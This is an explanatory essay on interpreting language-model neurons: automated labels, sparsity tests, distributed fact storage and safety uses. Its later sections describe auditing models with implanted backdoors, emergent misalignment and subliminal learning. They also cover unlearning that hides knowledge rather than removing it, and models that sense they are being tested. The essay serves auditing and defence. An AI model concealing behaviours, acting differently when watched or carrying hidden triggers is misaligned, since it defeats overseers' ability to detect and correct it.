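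Reading by hand still allows deeper investigation. A person puzzled by a neuron can invent a new test, look at the next word instead of the previous ones, or come up with a new concept. Early automatic methods produced one description from one set of passages. Later systems have narrowed this gap. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for image models that generates and edits pictures, checks how a unit responds, and plans further experiments. Tigges and colleagues used agents that do similar work on text.

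Both people and automated systems can mislabel a neuron if they look only at the passages that activate it most strongly. All 917,504 descriptions in the Transluce set are subject to this bias, because each is based on 10 to 20 of the neuron's strongest examples. The bias is easier to correct in an automated system than in human labeling, since one change to the system applies to every neuron. Choi and colleagues note that they could easily change theirs to use passages that activate the neuron less strongly.

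## From single neurons to the whole network

Someone could read accurate descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and still be unable to explain why the model gives a particular answer, because each description covers one neuron and the answer comes from many neurons and attention layers working together. We therefore can't tell how much of the model the descriptions explain from their accuracy alone.

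### What a complete account would need

An account of a model is complete to the extent that someone who has only the account can predict what the model will do. Arora and colleagues' completeness score is narrower, since it measures how much of one behaviour remains without a circuit. To measure the completeness of a catalogue of neuron descriptions, researchers could replace every neuron's activations at once with the ones its description predicts. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 8.0 with all its neurons switched off, and 3.5 with the predicted activations. The catalogue then recovers (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 2.0), or 75%, of what the neurons contribute.

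Testing one neuron at a time can't show how much of the whole model the descriptions explain, because small errors in hundreds of thousands of predictions could cancel out or build up. So the 73% that Tigges and colleagues recovered by simulating individual neurons doesn't mean their descriptions explain 73% of the model.

Even a perfect catalogue of neurons would leave out attention. In Qwen3-8B, the neurons hold about two thirds of the parameters, and most of the rest are in the attention layers and the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. If a neuron for loud noises fires on the word "it" because the sentence mentioned an explosion earlier, the neuron's description may correctly predict the firing, but it won't explain how information about the explosion reached that word.

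A catalogue can also miss interactions between neurons. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 0 or 1, and a later neuron computes

output = ReLU(A + B − 1.5)

If only A or only B is active, the later neuron's output is 0. If both are active, it is 0.5. A researcher who activates A alone and then B alone will see no effect either time, and may conclude that neither affects the later neuron.

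Weak activations are a third gap, because thousands of them could matter together even if each has almost no effect. If 10,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the same logit, they raise it by 100, far more than one strong neuron that adds 5. If each neuron is instead equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 0.01, the total change is typically only about 1. Researchers can test which case is closer to a real model by removing all the weak activations together.

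### Removing the weak activations

In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that process a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

A 2.9% rise would take a model's loss from 2.00 to about 2.06, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would typically fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So, at least on typical text, the thousands of weak activations in these experts can't be adding up in the same direction to produce most of the experts' effect on the model's predictions.

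This makes interpreting neurons easier. Tigges and colleagues also found that they could describe stronger activations more precisely, so the activations that matter most tend to have the best descriptions.

But an average rise in loss can hide larger damage to particular abilities. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text takes little reasoning, so a model could get much worse at multi-step problems while its average loss barely changed. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those where the gate and up values are both negative. These are usually small because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. If reasoning depends on them, zeroing activations just because they are weak would impair it.

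### The same test on 23 models

In November 2026, inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It limited the rise in loss to 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep.

The result for the original model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, depends on which neurons you count. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. That would fit a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. But the original rule keeps all the shared neurons, however weak their activations. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12%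 was enough, which would be about 550 neurons per layer, compared with 320 in the original result.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
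|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The test may exaggerate this growth because its limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, is stricter for larger models. They usually have a lower loss to begin with, so the same percentage is a smaller absolute change. A model with a loss of 3.5 can get worse by 0.10, while one with a loss of 2.0 can get worse by only 0.06.

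The counts may also be too high for all the models, because the test ranks neurons by activation. A weakly activated neuron with a long output vector can affect the stream more than a strongly activated one with a short output vector. Ranking neurons by activation times output vector length might meet the same limit with fewer neurons.

inneratom-ai's title says that language models are "not already clean", but these counts don't show whether neurons are readable. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and have a clear label for each of them. The results do weaken the idea that sparsity makes a large model easy to read, because the number of neurons involved keeps growing. It is also unclear how far they apply to the most capable commercial models. testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose architectures are secret.

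### How much there would be to read

One person spending a minute on each neuron would take about 2.4 years of full-time work to inspect the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. If every neuron already had a label and each label took five seconds to read, reading them all would still take about ten weeks. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, reading the labels would take about 19 hours.

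An AI agent could read the labels much faster than a person, but at 15 tokens each, it would have to process about 4.3 million tokens to explain one token of output. The person would then depend on the agent's summary, which might leave out the neurons that matter.

Researchers can't save work by describing only the 21.5% of neurons that one token needs, because other tokens need different ones. If each token needed a random 21.5%, ten tokens would together need 91% of the neurons (1 − 0.785^10), and 20 would need over 99%. The totals would be lower for real text, because related text activates many of the same neurons, but a catalogue meant for any text would still have to cover nearly every neuron.

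Explaining a narrower behavior takes far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for a model's choice between two verb forms. The sparsity test counts every neuron needed to keep predictions nearly intact, including those that handle spelling, style and information for later tokens. Most of these neurons would not affect whether the model prefers "are" to "is".

Describing neurons in groups also reduces the amount of reading. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes treating each expert in a mixture-of-experts model as one interpretable module. It reports that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and that the router sends each expert a restricted set of related tokens. One description per expert could then replace hundreds of neuron descriptions, though it would not show what each neuron does. The proposal is hard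 to apply to dense models, where every neuron processes every token.

### Where a model stores a fact

Facts are a useful test of whether descriptions of single neurons can be combined to show what a whole model knows. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact is usually spread across multiple neurons, so a researcher can't count on finding one neuron labeled with it. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, and the model could recall the fact through several different paths.

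The neurons that help a model complete "The capital of France is" might have labels such as "France", "capital cities" and "large European cities". All three labels are related to the fact that Paris is the capital, but none contains it. A model that wrongly gave Lyon as the capital could have neurons that fire on the same three subjects. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would have to check which city each neuron promotes and add up the effects. When several neurons promote "Paris", switching off any one of them has little effect.

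Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are readable even though they are distributed. Their evidence supports this in the sense that someone tracing a known fact can understand why most of the neurons take part. It doesn't show that someone could discover which facts a model knows by browsing its neurons. "Related" is a loose standard, since a "France" neuron is related to thousands of facts. A good control would pair the neurons involved in recalling one fact with a different fact and count how many neurons judges still call related.

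Sharing neurons in this way may help explain how language models can store more facts than they have neurons without superposition, a question Linsefors raises. There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons out of 1,000, so neurons for countries, types of city and so on could take part in many facts without mixing unrelated subjects. Deleting a "France" neuron to remove one fact could therefore damage many others.

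*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports much more localised storage in Qwen2.5-7B. It describes "entity cells", early-layer neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other named thing. For many entities, suppressing a few neurons made the model unable to recall facts about that entity. Activating a single neuron often steered the model towards those facts. The neurons also responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, so they weren't just detecting one string of letters.

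These results can both be true, because recognising an entity is a different step from producing a fact about it. A model could use a few early neurons to recognise "France" and then many later ones to produce "Paris", "euro" or "Macron". Suppressing the early neurons would block all those facts, but reading them wouldn't reveal the facts. The studies also used different models, and *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found entity cells for a substantial subset of entities, but not all.

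Testing single facts can also miss damage to a model's ability to combine them. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes small experimental models with a separate memory. The researchers deleted random parts of this memory and tested the models on single facts and on questions that required combining two facts in ways not covered by training.

| Memory parameters deleted | Single facts correct | Two-step answers correct |
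|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |

Before any deletion, the models answered 80.7% of the two-step questions correctly. After losing half the memory, they answered 2% correctly. If missing facts had caused all the additional failures, accuracy would have been about 50% (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.81, where 0.79 is the share of single facts the models still recalled), so the deletion must also have damaged how the models combined facts. The memory parameters aren't MLP neurons in an ordinary language model, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows why a catalogue that predicts each fact individually could still fail to predict what a model does with two of them.

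### What neurons are useful for now

Researchers can use neurons for practical work without a complete account of the model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is more important to detect misbehaviour from internal activity. Another is that more incidents need investigating. The change reflects what the team considers urgent and isn't evidence that a full account is impossible.

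In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons from open-weight models on several safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

That ranking makes sense because a linear classifier that reads a layer's neurons can put all its weight on one of them, so with enough labelled examples it should do at least as well as the best single neuron on similar text. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has examples of the harm yet, because a developer could choose a neuron from its description and start monitoring immediately.

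The neurons did better at steering, where they matched trained methods. Steering requires only a vector that reliably pushes the output in the intended direction, and it can work even if many other neurons represent the same concept.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours that finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, had hidden in models. Some of their test models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. A third group had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to that trait.

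Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. If finetuning noticeably changed 200 of 458,752 neurons, an auditor could start by reading those 200. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in the original training, so existing labels can remain useful. Their methods helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the models' weights.

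This approach requires the original model, and it finds only what finetuning changed, so it misses problems the original model already had. Deliberately implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave a clear mark on a model, while months of varied training change many neurons for many reasons.

Their last case study was on unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They examined public models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, presumably by making the model respond differently whenever it recognised a forbidden subject. Someone who tested only the model's answers could easily mistake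 this for forgetting.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a trained alternative that describes the whole residual-stream vector at a token in a few paragraphs. One language model turns the vector into text, and a second reconstructs the vector from that text. Training rewards both models according to how accurate the reconstruction is.

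The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the misalignment.

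A few paragraphs are far easier to read than hundreds of thousands of neuron labels, but they can contain false statements. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Their reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors, so the descriptions are also incomplete.

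Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training, and their activations are exact even when their labels are wrong. The two studies used different tests, so they can't show which method is better for auditing. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a possible common test, AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours.

### When nobody finds a neuron

Auditors often want to confirm that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal or knowledge of how to make a weapon. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that harmful behaviour is hard to rule out because nobody understands models' internal mechanisms well enough to predict it. Failing to find something in a model's neurons is weak evidence that it is absent, unless the search would probably have found it if it were there.

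Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents concept X. The auditor's search never gives a false positive, but it sometimes misses X when the model does represent it.

| Chance that the search finds X if it is present | Chance that X is present after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A search by neuron label can often miss X even when each step usually works, because every step has to succeed. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that X, if present, has its own neuron, an 80% chance that the text collection contains something that activates it, a 70% chance that the label mentions X, and a 90% chance that the auditor notices it. The search would then find X, if present, only about 30% of the time, and a failed search would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that X is present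 from 50% to 41%.

Reading more labels can't fix all of these problems. If X is a combination of several neurons, like the fact about Paris, an auditor may miss it even after reading every label correctly. If X appears only after a secret trigger, the auditor needs text that contains the trigger or a way to find the trigger from the weights.

"No single neuron detects X" is therefore much easier to support than "the model doesn't represent X". To test the narrower claim, a researcher can collect labelled examples with and without X and have a computer score how well each neuron separates them, checking both positive and negative activations. The examples should be varied enough that other topics can't explain the result, and the researcher should check any promising neurons on new examples.

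To conclude that the model doesn't represent X, a researcher also needs to search combinations of neurons. A linear classifier is a good start because it covers every direction in a layer, including every single neuron. If a well-trained classifier can't detect X in any layer, that is much stronger evidence of absence than failing to find a single neuron that does. But the model may still represent X in a way that a linear classifier can't detect, or only on inputs unlike the researcher's examples.

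Some claims have no reliable labels to train a classifier on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when a model suspected it was being tested, which they could not observe directly. They compared test transcripts with real use and rewrote some tests to be more realistic. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often in the rewritten tests than in the originals, as expected if the method measured suspicion. An auditor who reports no suspicion has a stronger case if they have shown that the same method detects it where it is likely.

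Models with implanted behaviours could give a more direct estimate of how often a search fails. Auditors would search them, along with some unaltered models to measure false alarms, without knowing what each one contained. If they found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, they could be 95% confident that their method misses no more than about 5% of similar cases. This estimate might not hold for behaviours that arose by accident or that a model had learned to conceal, because those could be harder to find.
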